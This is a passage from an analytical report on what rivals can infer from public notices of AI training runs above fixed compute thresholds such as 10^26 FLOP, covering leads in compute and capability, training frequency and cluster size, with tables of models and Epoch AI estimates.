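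Estimates for whole companies avoid having to match developers to buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines the companies' power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures to estimate how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, used the least, equivalent to 615,000. Epoch AI says the ranges involve "some guesswork", but even large errors would hardly change what the estimates imply about 10^26 FLOP.

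If each company devoted only a tenth of its computing power to a single training run, OpenAI would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days and SpaceXAI in about 48, on the same assumptions about speed and utilisation. At the bottom of its range, SpaceXAI would need about 53 days (own calculation). Rivals have little reason to doubt that all five could easily do such a run, so they would probably learn very little from seeing those names on New York's list.

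### When everyone has crossed

Fixed thresholds are likely to produce many more such unsurprising notices. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning extrapolated current trends to forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Their median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% range 45 to 148).

Epoch AI's itemised list is a partial check on these forecasts, because it ends too early to show whether either is on course. It had 33 models in mid-2025, and that number would have to grow fivefold in three and a half years, or almost 60% a year (own calculation), to reach the forecast of 165. The number above 10^26 would have to grow far faster, since only two models on the list have numerical estimates above that level, and one of those is speculative.

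Epoch AI's own projection rises even faster. Its median scenario has about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The projection covers only models Epoch considers notable, for example because they are widely cited or set a new record, so the total could be higher once 10^26 falls well behind the frontier. By 2030, training compute that put a model at the frontier in 2025 would be about average for a notable model. A higher fixed threshold would only delay this. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later and also number more than 100 by 2030.

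Some of these models may come from developers that have already been publicly named. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers, by this report's count, and New York's list will name each developer only once. Many of the next hundred models will probably come from companies whose rivals already know they can train above the threshold.

A fixed threshold eventually loses its value as training runs grow. Suppose one developer's largest run grows fivefold each year, the industry's recent rate, and rivals' best estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year, 10^26 in the second, 5 × 10^26 in the third and 2.5 × 10^27 in the fourth, each within a factor of 10. Learning whether the developer has crossed 10^26 FLOP would give rivals 0.54 bits in the first year, one bit in the second, 0.54 in the third and 0.09 in the fourth (own calculation). The threshold separates developers well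 for only two or three years, after which rivals can predict nearly every answer.

As computing capacity grows, performing 10^26 operations takes less time. The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI's cluster opened in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. After two more doublings, the record site would need about a week, compared with 29 days for xAI's cluster (own calculation).

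Cheaper chips also bring smaller companies over the threshold. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power of a dollar's worth of AI chips doubled about every two years. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the access effect. Better methods also raise the performance of the largest investors, so they can stay ahead even as others reach their earlier levels. New names on a list of reporting companies therefore don't show that the leaders' advantage has shrunk.

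Better methods also change what a notice implies about capability. Epoch AI reports estimates that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of training compute 1.8 to 5.3 times as effective each year. At those rates, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2028 could produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 6 to 150 times as much compute in 2025 (own calculation).

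## Does a yes-or-no notice hide the size of the lead?

A single notice hides most of a lead in compute, because it gives only a lower bound on how much the developer used. Notices from two developers show how much earlier one crossed the threshold, if the crossing dates are reliable. Neither one notice nor two is good evidence of a lead in capability. In early 2025, the first developer to pass 10^26 FLOP, by public estimates, released a model that scored slightly lower than a rival's model that had used about a hundredth of the compute.

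### How far above the line a run might be

Birch, the invented company from earlier, used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Alder appears on a public list for runs above 10^26 FLOP, Birch can't tell whether Alder used less compute than it did or many times more. To estimate Alder's compute more closely, Birch needs some idea of how run sizes are usually distributed above a threshold.

A common model for quantities with many moderate values and a few enormous ones, such as personal fortunes, is the Pareto distribution. If run sizes follow it, the chance that a run above the threshold is also above k times the threshold is

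k^(−α)

The exponent α controls how quickly runs become rarer as they get larger. The threshold isn't in the formula, so the result is the same for 10^25 and 10^26. With an illustrative α of 1, half of notified runs use at least twice the threshold and one in ten uses at least ten times. Birch would then estimate a 67% chance that Alder had used more compute than Birch, and a 33% chance that Alder had used more than twice as much (own calculation).

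A third company that sees identical notices from two developers can estimate the gap between their run sizes. If the sizes are independent and follow the same Pareto distribution with shape parameter α, the chance that the larger is more than r times the smaller is r^(−α). With α at 1, the larger run is more than twice the size of the smaller half the time, and more than ten times the size a tenth of the time (own calculation).

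Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP allows a rough check. It has numerical estimates for 25 models, and the α that fits them best is 0.96 (standard error about 0.19). The table compares the list with three values of α (own calculations).

| | At least 2 times the threshold | At least 5 times | At least 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 71% | 45% | 32% |
| α = 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
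| α = 1.5 | 35% | 9% | 3% |
| Epoch AI's list | 64% | 24% | 8% |

An α of 1 fits the largest runs well, but it predicts more runs just above the threshold than the list contains. Kumar and Manning avoided fitting a standard distribution in their forecasts because they weren't sure that any standard distribution matched past run sizes.

Their forecasts also suggest that the one-in-ten figure won't hold for a fixed threshold. In the median projection, 7 of the 45 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 are also above 10^26, or 16%. The share rises to 31% at the end of 2026 and 49% at the end of 2028 (own calculation). A notice tied to a fixed threshold therefore hides larger differences over time. One in ten is a better guess for a threshold close to the largest current runs, because the projection for the end of 2026 has 24 models above 10^26 FLOP and two of them above 10^27.

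As in the Omaha example, hardware limits how large a run can be. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 20 runs a month would come to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days (own calculation). A rival who knew only that a 100-day run at that site had passed 10^25 FLOP could place its size only within a 140-fold range, or a 14-fold range if the threshold were 10^26. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would make both ranges more than ten times as wide.

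### What two crossing dates show

Alder passed 10^26 FLOP two and a half months before Birch. A rival can work out that lead in time from the dates alone, but needs further assumptions to convert it into compute. If both companies' compute grows g-fold a year, a lead of t years corresponds to a factor of

g^t

If compute keeps growing at the industry's recent rate of five times a year, a six-month lead means having about 2.2 times (√5) as much compute. Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which gives a lead of 2.0 to 2.4 times (own calculation). The same formula converts Alder's lead of two and a half months into 1.4 times as much compute, but the true figure is 2.7 times once both runs have finished. The estimate is off because training runs come in large steps and the crossing dates depend partly on when each company started.

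A leader whose compute grows fivefold a year takes about 17 months to get from 10^26 FLOP to the next threshold, 10^27. During that time, rivals learn nothing from notices about changes in the gap. If a follower crosses 10^26 six months after the leader and then grows tenfold a year, the leader will be only 1.2 times ahead when it reaches 10^27. If the follower stops growing after crossing 10^26, the leader will be ten times ahead. The notices would be the same in both cases until shortly after the leader reaches 10^27, when the fast-growing follower would cross it too (own calculation).

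The dates also have to be right. The public lists described earlier don't reliably show when a crossing happened, so an outsider will often use the finished model's release date instead. If each release is equally likely to come at any time from zero to six months after its crossing, and the two delays are independent, a true lead of two months will appear reversed about 22% of the time. A lead of more than six months can't appear reversed, but it may look up to six months too long or too short (own calculation).

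### The record of first crossings

The public record can be used to test these inferences, although it consists of estimates rather than notices. The table shows the first model from each developer that Epoch AI puts above a threshold. Most release dates come from *Compute-intensive models*, part of Epoch AI's database. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

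| Threshold | Developer | Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Months after first developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | – | 125.8 |
| 10^25 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 9 | none |
| 10^25 | Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10 | none |
| 10^25 | Mistral AI | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 | 120.9 |
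| 10^25 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 12 | 126.6 |
| 10^25 | NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 15 | none |
| 10^25 | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16 | 127.7 |
| 10^25 | xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 17 | 130.4 |
| 10^25 | ByteDance | Doubao-pro | October 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 19 | none |
| 10^26 | xAI | Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | – | 138.7 |
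| 10^26 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.6 to 2 × 10^26, disputed | 0 if it crossed | 137.2 |
| 10^26 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 3 | 143.1 |

The table omits three models on the list, from Aramco, Huawei and Inflection, at 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With those included, the median developer's first model above 10^25 used about 1.7 times the threshold, and no first model used more than five times the threshold (own calculation). First crossings tend to be closer to the threshold than the Pareto formula with α at 1 suggests, perhaps because many developers were using nearly all the compute they could afford.

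At 10^25 FLOP, the crossing dates were a fair guide to when some developers caught up with GPT-4. Anthropic crossed 12 months after OpenAI, with a model that scored about the same as GPT-4. Meta crossed after 16 months, also with a comparable score. Mistral crossed after 11 months, but its model scored almost five points lower, and it matched GPT-4 only with Mistral Large 2, five months later. However, the index is imprecise for models this old. GPT-4's score has a range of 114.6 to 132.7, which includes every score in the first part of the table.

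The crossing dates left out developers that caught up without reaching the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. The model scored 125.5, close to GPT-4's score, and used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A rival watching only for crossings would have missed it.

A lead at a threshold can also disappear before the follower gets there. If its training compute had grown fivefold a year, OpenAI would have been training models with about 10^26 FLOP when Anthropic crossed 10^25 in March 2024. But Epoch AI estimates 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, and 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, from May 2024. In June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 on the index against GPT-4o's 128.3, so OpenAI's one-year lead at 10^25 had become a small deficit, though well within the index's margin of error.

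Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) helps explain why the growth rate was misleading. The fivefold figure describes the largest training runs, which often didn't produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

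The crossings of 10^26 FLOP were a poor guide to capability. xAI released Grok-3 about three months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used three times as much compute. Yet Claude Opus 4 scored more than four points higher on the index. The best score on the index rose by about a point a month between December 2024 and November 2025, so four points equaled roughly four months of progress (own calculation). OpenAI's o1, released two months before Grok-3, also scored higher than Grok-3.

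OpenAI's own crossing is hard to pin down. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate low-precision, but OpenAI staff have described a larger run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread training over several clusters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, treats the tenfold increase over GPT-4 as fact, which would mean about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A later Epoch AI article also points to a higher figure, because Epoch expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

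If the higher estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are right, xAI released its first model above 10^26 FLOP only ten days before OpenAI did. If the lower estimate is right, OpenAI crossed later, on a date that outsiders can't determine. A reliable yes-or-no answer about whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold would settle which case is true.

Google's crossing of 10^26 is missing. Epoch AI has no numerical estimate of training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first version scored 144.0, higher than all three models in the second part of the table. It also has none for OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 in April 2025. A comparison of crossing dates that spring would have left out two of the strongest models available.

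### Strong models from smaller runs

A company can train a more capable model with less compute than it used for an earlier one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out six months later and scored almost 13 points higher. If GPT-4.5 passed 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 didn't, a rule requiring a notice for each model above that threshold would have alerted rivals only to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

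The reason was a change in post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then found reinforcement learning methods that taught models to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving depends on the benchmark, and the evidence for the estimate is limited.

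OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, training data and time than the company had while competitors were gaining on it. Anthropic's models had been ahead at writing software. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an earlier, smaller Anthropic model. But Epoch AI's index puts GPT-4.5 about three points above Anthropic's best model from October 2024, so which company led depended on the test.

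A second reason is inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. The legal thresholds don't count this computation when the model is serving users. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.8, and o1 scored 142.3 a month later. If OpenAI built o1 on a model similar to GPT-4o, much of the difference came from reasoning training and longer answers rather than a much larger pre-training run, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this.

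A third reason is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues express this as

p = f(b)

where p is performance, b is training compute and f represents the training methods available at the time. A notice gives a minimum for b but no information about f. Alder's 2.7-fold lead in compute would be worth nothing if Birch's methods were 2.7 times as efficient. At the rates of algorithmic progress Epoch AI reports, the industry improves by that much every 7 to 20 months (own calculation). Companies don't all improve together, however. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to make some discoveries of their own and keep them private, which can strengthen a lead that also rests on compute.

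DeepSeek has combined efficient designs with reinforcement learning. Its V3 model had 685 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula from earlier gives 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (own calculation). According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek built R1, V3.1 and V3.2 on the same design. *DeepSeek V4*, a technical summary by 1011-a, puts V3.2's post-training compute at more than a tenth of its pre-training compute, so the model's total was probably still only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

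The table compares these models with some of the largest runs. The DeepSeek figures are this report's own estimates, and the one for R1 includes the roughly 20% that Erben and colleagues reported for its later stages.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
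| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 143.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |

R1 scored almost the same as Grok-3, which used more than a hundred times as much compute. V3.2 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4 with perhaps a fortieth of the compute, though it came out more than six months later and could benefit from newer methods. These results make it very unlikely that Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 led in capability by anything like as much as they led in compute, though both differences in score are within the index's margin of error and so don't prove that DeepSeek's models were better.

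DeepSeek's 2026 flagship, V4-Pro, was almost exactly at the EU threshold. DeepSeek's technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens, which implies at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If post-training added another 10%, as it did for V3.2, the total would be just over 10^25 (own calculation). A yes for V4-Pro would therefore depend on differences of a few percent in how the compute was counted. It would also come more than three years after GPT-4, and rivals could infer very little from it about how close DeepSeek was to the best American models.

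Estimates of the gap in capability are much smaller than the gap in compute would suggest. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail leading American releases by about seven months on average. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that models anyone can download, including DeepSeek's, have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Grok 4 used about 53 times as much compute as V4-Pro's pre-training. If compute grows fivefold a year, a rival would infer a lead of about 30 months (own calculation), four to seven times the measured lag.

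Outsiders can't make this comparison for every leading Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, a day after its release. I found no published estimate of its training compute. If Moonshot appeared on a list of developers that had crossed 10^26 FLOP, rivals would learn something new about its resources, but they could already measure the model's abilities by using it.

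Notices also leave out the compute that companies spend on finding better methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Its projected spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. A rival that saw the smaller run would probably have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI was scaling back.

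The connection between compute and capability may become stronger again. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon make up a large share of total compute, and further gains would require larger runs. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* later quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 processors. Even at the speed of the older H100 and the same 40% utilisation as before, 100,000 processors would perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (own calculation). That would exceed the higher estimate for GPT-4.5, so the prediction was probably right.

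## Do repeated notices reveal how often a rival trains?

With a dated public notice for each large run, a rival could estimate fairly well how often a developer trains. No current law produces such a series of notices. New York's list will name each company once, California's developers publish transparency reports when they release new models, and the European Commission keeps its notices confidential. Even the Commission's files would leave out some training, because one notice covers everything a developer later builds on the same pre-training run.

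A developer may file several notices because it trains several models above the same threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. The dates of those notices help show how often it trains. A developer may also file one notice when it crosses 10^25 FLOP and another when it later crosses 10^26, and those dates help show how fast its training runs are growing.

### Several models above the same threshold

Suppose Birch sees four notices from Alder in two years, each for a separate run. The obvious estimate is two runs a year, but its reliability depends on how regular Alder's schedule is. If the runs come at random times with a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the relative error of the estimate is about

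1/√n

where n is the number of notices. Four notices leave an error of about 50%, and sixteen leave 25%. The true rate will be further off than that about a third of the time. For Alder, the 95% range runs from 0.5 to 5.1 runs a year (own calculation), so Birch couldn't rule out a run every ten weeks or one every 22 months.

Sixteen notices would narrow the range considerably, but at two runs a year they would take eight years. They could take longer. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. If a dozen developers shared those equally, each would produce about 1.25 a year and need almost 13 years to reach sixteen (own calculation). Few developers are likely to keep training at the same rate for that long.

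Birch would learn a regular schedule much faster. Say Alder aims to start a run every six months and usually misses the planned date by about a month. Birch can estimate the interval by dividing the time between the first and fourth notices by three. Only the errors in those two dates affect the estimate, and the division shrinks them, so the estimate is off by about half a month, or 8%. If each delay also pushes back every later run, the error is closer to 10% (own calculations).

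Birch can also check whether the schedule looks regular. Suppose the three gaps between notices add up to 18 months. If Alder started runs at random, all three gaps would be between five and seven months long only about 2% of the time (own calculation), so gaps like these would be fairly good evidence of a plan. Clustered notices are harder to interpret, since a developer may train a large model and two smaller ones in a single campaign, and Birch might mistake one decision for three.

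A fixed threshold creates another problem, because the number of notices can rise even if the developer trains no more often. Suppose Alder trains four models every year, one as large as it can manage and the others at a third, a tenth and a thirtieth of that size. Its largest run uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year and grows fivefold annually. One model passes the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the first year, two in the second and all four in the third (own calculation). A rival counting notices would think Alder was training four times as often in the third year as in the first.

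The same thing happens in forecasts for the whole industry. Kumar and Manning expect more new models to exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP each year than the year before, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run stays about the same. A rival could correct for this if it knew the size of each run, but threshold notices don't include run sizes.

### Runs that rivals never see

All of these estimates assume that every large run leads to a notice. That assumption doesn't hold for New York's list, which has one entry per company, so a rival can't calculate an interval from it.

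Other rules may miss runs that never lead to a product. The AI Act leaves out models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, according to the European Commission's FAQ, and its application to other unreleased models is disputed. If v is the share of runs that rivals can see, then

notices per year = v × runs per year

Suppose Birch counts two notices a year and thinks that v, the share of Alder's runs it can see, is between 30% and 90%. Alder might then be doing between 2.2 and 6.7 runs a year (own calculation). More notices wouldn't help much, because they would only give Birch a more precise figure for the runs it can see. To learn the total, Birch needs separate evidence about v, perhaps from a leak or former employees.

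The visible share can also change without outsiders noticing. If Alder goes from four runs a year to six while the visible share falls from 75% to 50%, Birch counts three notices in both years. Birch would conclude that nothing had changed, although Alder had increased its training runs by 50%.

Interviews with AI researchers give some reason to expect the visible share to fall. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills increasingly to themselves. In twelve interviews, researchers pointed out that releasing such a model could help competitors, and in ten they mentioned that serving customers uses chips that a company could devote to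 research.

Participants in ten interviews also said the need for revenue and investment works against secrecy. One participant, a startup founder, thought people overrated the chance of secrecy because large developers have to keep raising money. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were recruited through personal contacts, so the count of seventeen is a rough guide to opinion in the field and can't be used to set a value for v.

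Kumar and Manning's forecast doesn't estimate what share of large training runs are kept secret. They assume that 40% of the compute used for AI in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models that developers release, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest includes compute for answering users' questions and running small experiments, so the 40% figure doesn't imply that 60% of large runs are secret.

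One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed described a practice that could hide some of the largest training runs. A developer trains a big base model but never releases it, partly because it would be expensive to run and partly because competitors could copy its abilities by training on its answers. The developer instead uses it to train cheaper models and sells those. In the EU, the base model's training compute doesn't count towards the cheaper models' totals, so a notice about one of them wouldn't reveal the base model's size.

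### Several releases from one run

Under the EU's new-model rule, a developer's later work on a pre-training run belongs to the same model. The Commission explains in the FAQ that developers make frequent small changes to their models, and sometimes large ones that they sell under a new name, and that it couldn't find a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that don't. It describes the approach as provisional.

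Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with the draft, notes that the one-third limit on added compute applies only to outside companies that modify a model. The original provider's later training never produces a new model, however much compute it uses.

If Alder added another 2 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning to its finished model, half as much compute as it had already used, it wouldn't need to send a second notice. A different company doing the same work on the same model would exceed the one-third limit and have to notify the Commission. A rival with access to both companies' notices would learn about the other company's training but not Alder's. Such omissions will matter more if developers keep shifting compute towards post-training.

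One model can also lead to two notices. When the European Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, the Commission requires the provider to notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Anyone who counted notices without reading them could mistake the second for a new training run.

The EU rule helps rivals estimate how often a developer trains in one way, because it counts large pre-training runs and ignores new names for old models. Rivals would still struggle to match notices with products. The Commission says that outsiders may need non-public technical details to determine whether a release is a new model. It also notes that the grace period for models already on the market in August 2025 may cover a version released today. A developer could therefore release a strong new product in late 2026 without a new notice and still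 follow every rule.

### One developer crossing successive thresholds

When one developer crosses two thresholds a factor of ten apart, the dates give an average growth rate for its runs. If m months pass between the crossings, the runs have grown each year by a factor of

10^(12/m)

Alder crossed 10^26 FLOP in mid-March. If it crosses 10^27 eighteen months later, its compute has grown by a factor of 4.6 a year. An error of one month in the interval changes this estimate by about 8 or 9%. A rival that used release dates, each up to six months after the crossing, could observe an interval of 12 to 24 months and so estimate growth at between tenfold and 3.2-fold a year (own calculations).

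Three developers have a release that public estimates place above each threshold, although GPT-4.5's placement is disputed. The table applies the formula to their release dates (own calculations).

| Developer | First release above 10^25 FLOP | First release above 10^26 FLOP | Months apart | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2, August 2024 | Grok-3, February 2025 | 6 | 100-fold |
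| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 14 | 7.2-fold |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4.5, February 2025, if it crossed | 23 | 3.3-fold |

Anyone who used xAI's growth rate of 100-fold a year to predict the training compute of its next model would have guessed far too high. At that rate, compute would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the time Grok 4 came out in July 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, hardly more than Grok-3. xAI had opened its 100,000-chip cluster in July 2024, and that one purchase probably explains more of the jump between its two crossings than any steady trend does.

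The estimate for Anthropic looks much better. Its two models used about 1.6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which gives growth of about 6.8-fold a year, close to the 7.2-fold that the dates alone imply (own calculation). The match depended on both runs using about one and a half times their threshold amounts. If one run had barely crossed its threshold and the other had gone well past, the estimate from the dates would have been worse. The compute figure for Claude Opus 4 is also speculative.

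Growth in compute doesn't reveal how often a developer trains. Alder could get from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in two large steps or six small ones, and the dates on its two notices would be the same either way.

### What a start date adds

If a rival also knows when a run began, it can estimate the size of the cluster. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Twice as many chips take half as long. More generally,

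number of H100s ≈ 2.9 million / days from start to 10^26 FLOP

Any estimate of the number of chips depends on a guess about utilisation. A run that takes 29 days could involve 67,000 chips at 60% utilisation or 200,000 at 20%. If a rival is confident that nobody exceeds 60%, it can treat 67,000 as a minimum. Lower-precision arithmetic could halve that minimum to about 33,000 (own calculations), because such chips run about twice as fast at lower precision and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

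The formula also assumes that the cluster stays the same size. Suppose Alder starts with 50,000 chips and adds 100,000 more after 30 days. It passes 10^26 FLOP on about day 40, so a rival would estimate a cluster of about 74,000 chips, roughly half its actual size by then (own calculation). Under the Commission's guidelines, developers account for such changes by calculating the compute for each period separately and adding up the results, but an outsider who knows only the two dates can't do that.

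The table shows how quickly runs of different sizes would pass two thresholds, with the same speed and utilisation throughout (own calculations).

| H100s used for the run | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Days to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 59 | 585 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 293 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 146 |
| 500,000 | 6 | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 29 |

Filing delays quickly make the method unreliable for larger clusters. If a rule required a public notice within two weeks of passing 10^26 FLOP, a notice 29 days after the run began could reflect a crossing on any day from the 15th to the 29th. The cluster could therefore have had anywhere from 100,000 to 195,000 chips. Any cluster above about 210,000 chips would pass 10^26 within the first two weeks (own calculations). A notice on day 14 could therefore come from a company using 250,000 chips or a million, and rivals would learn little more than that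 a run existed.

Epoch AI estimates that all five leading developers had well over 210,000 H100s at the end of 2025, though they used those chips for many purposes. A notice at 10^27 FLOP would be more useful, since even a cluster of 500,000 chips would need about two months to do that much computation.

Rivals would also need to know the start date, which existing rules don't require developers to make public. Even if the EU notice were public, the developer wouldn't have to send another when it crossed the threshold. If a company published a framework in California or New York on the day its run began, rivals would have a possible start date but no crossing date to compare it with.

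### What release dates already show

Even without notices, rivals can see how often a company releases models. The table compares some prominent releases by three developers in 2025 and 2026. It leaves out many others, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which came between Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

| Developer | Earlier release | Later release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3, February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | About 5 months |
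| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 6 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | About 11 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | About 6 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | About 10 weeks |

The date for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), and the date for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Announcements*. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report.

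On these pairs, the interval between major releases fell by more than half from 2025 to the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic might now carry out a large pre-training run every ten or eleven weeks, since a company with enough chips can overlap its runs. They might also be doing more post-training on the same base model and releasing the results more often. OpenAI's version numbers suggest successive updates to one generation of models, but a developer can number its products however it likes.

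Counting all releases makes it harder to tell how often OpenAI trains. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two cheaper models later in September. OpenAI's *Release* page lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Sol came out together with GPT-6.2 Astra. Including GPT-6 Astra, that makes at least seven models in about eleven weeks. OpenAI trained Sol and Luna "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", which could mean the same pre-training run or separate ones. Under the EU rule, the seven would count as one model if they all came from the same run, and as seven if each had its own.

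Google's releases came even closer together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technology blog, dates Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November. For three models to come out in nine days, their training must have overlapped or they must have shared work on one base model, so the dates can't sensibly be read as one training run every four days.

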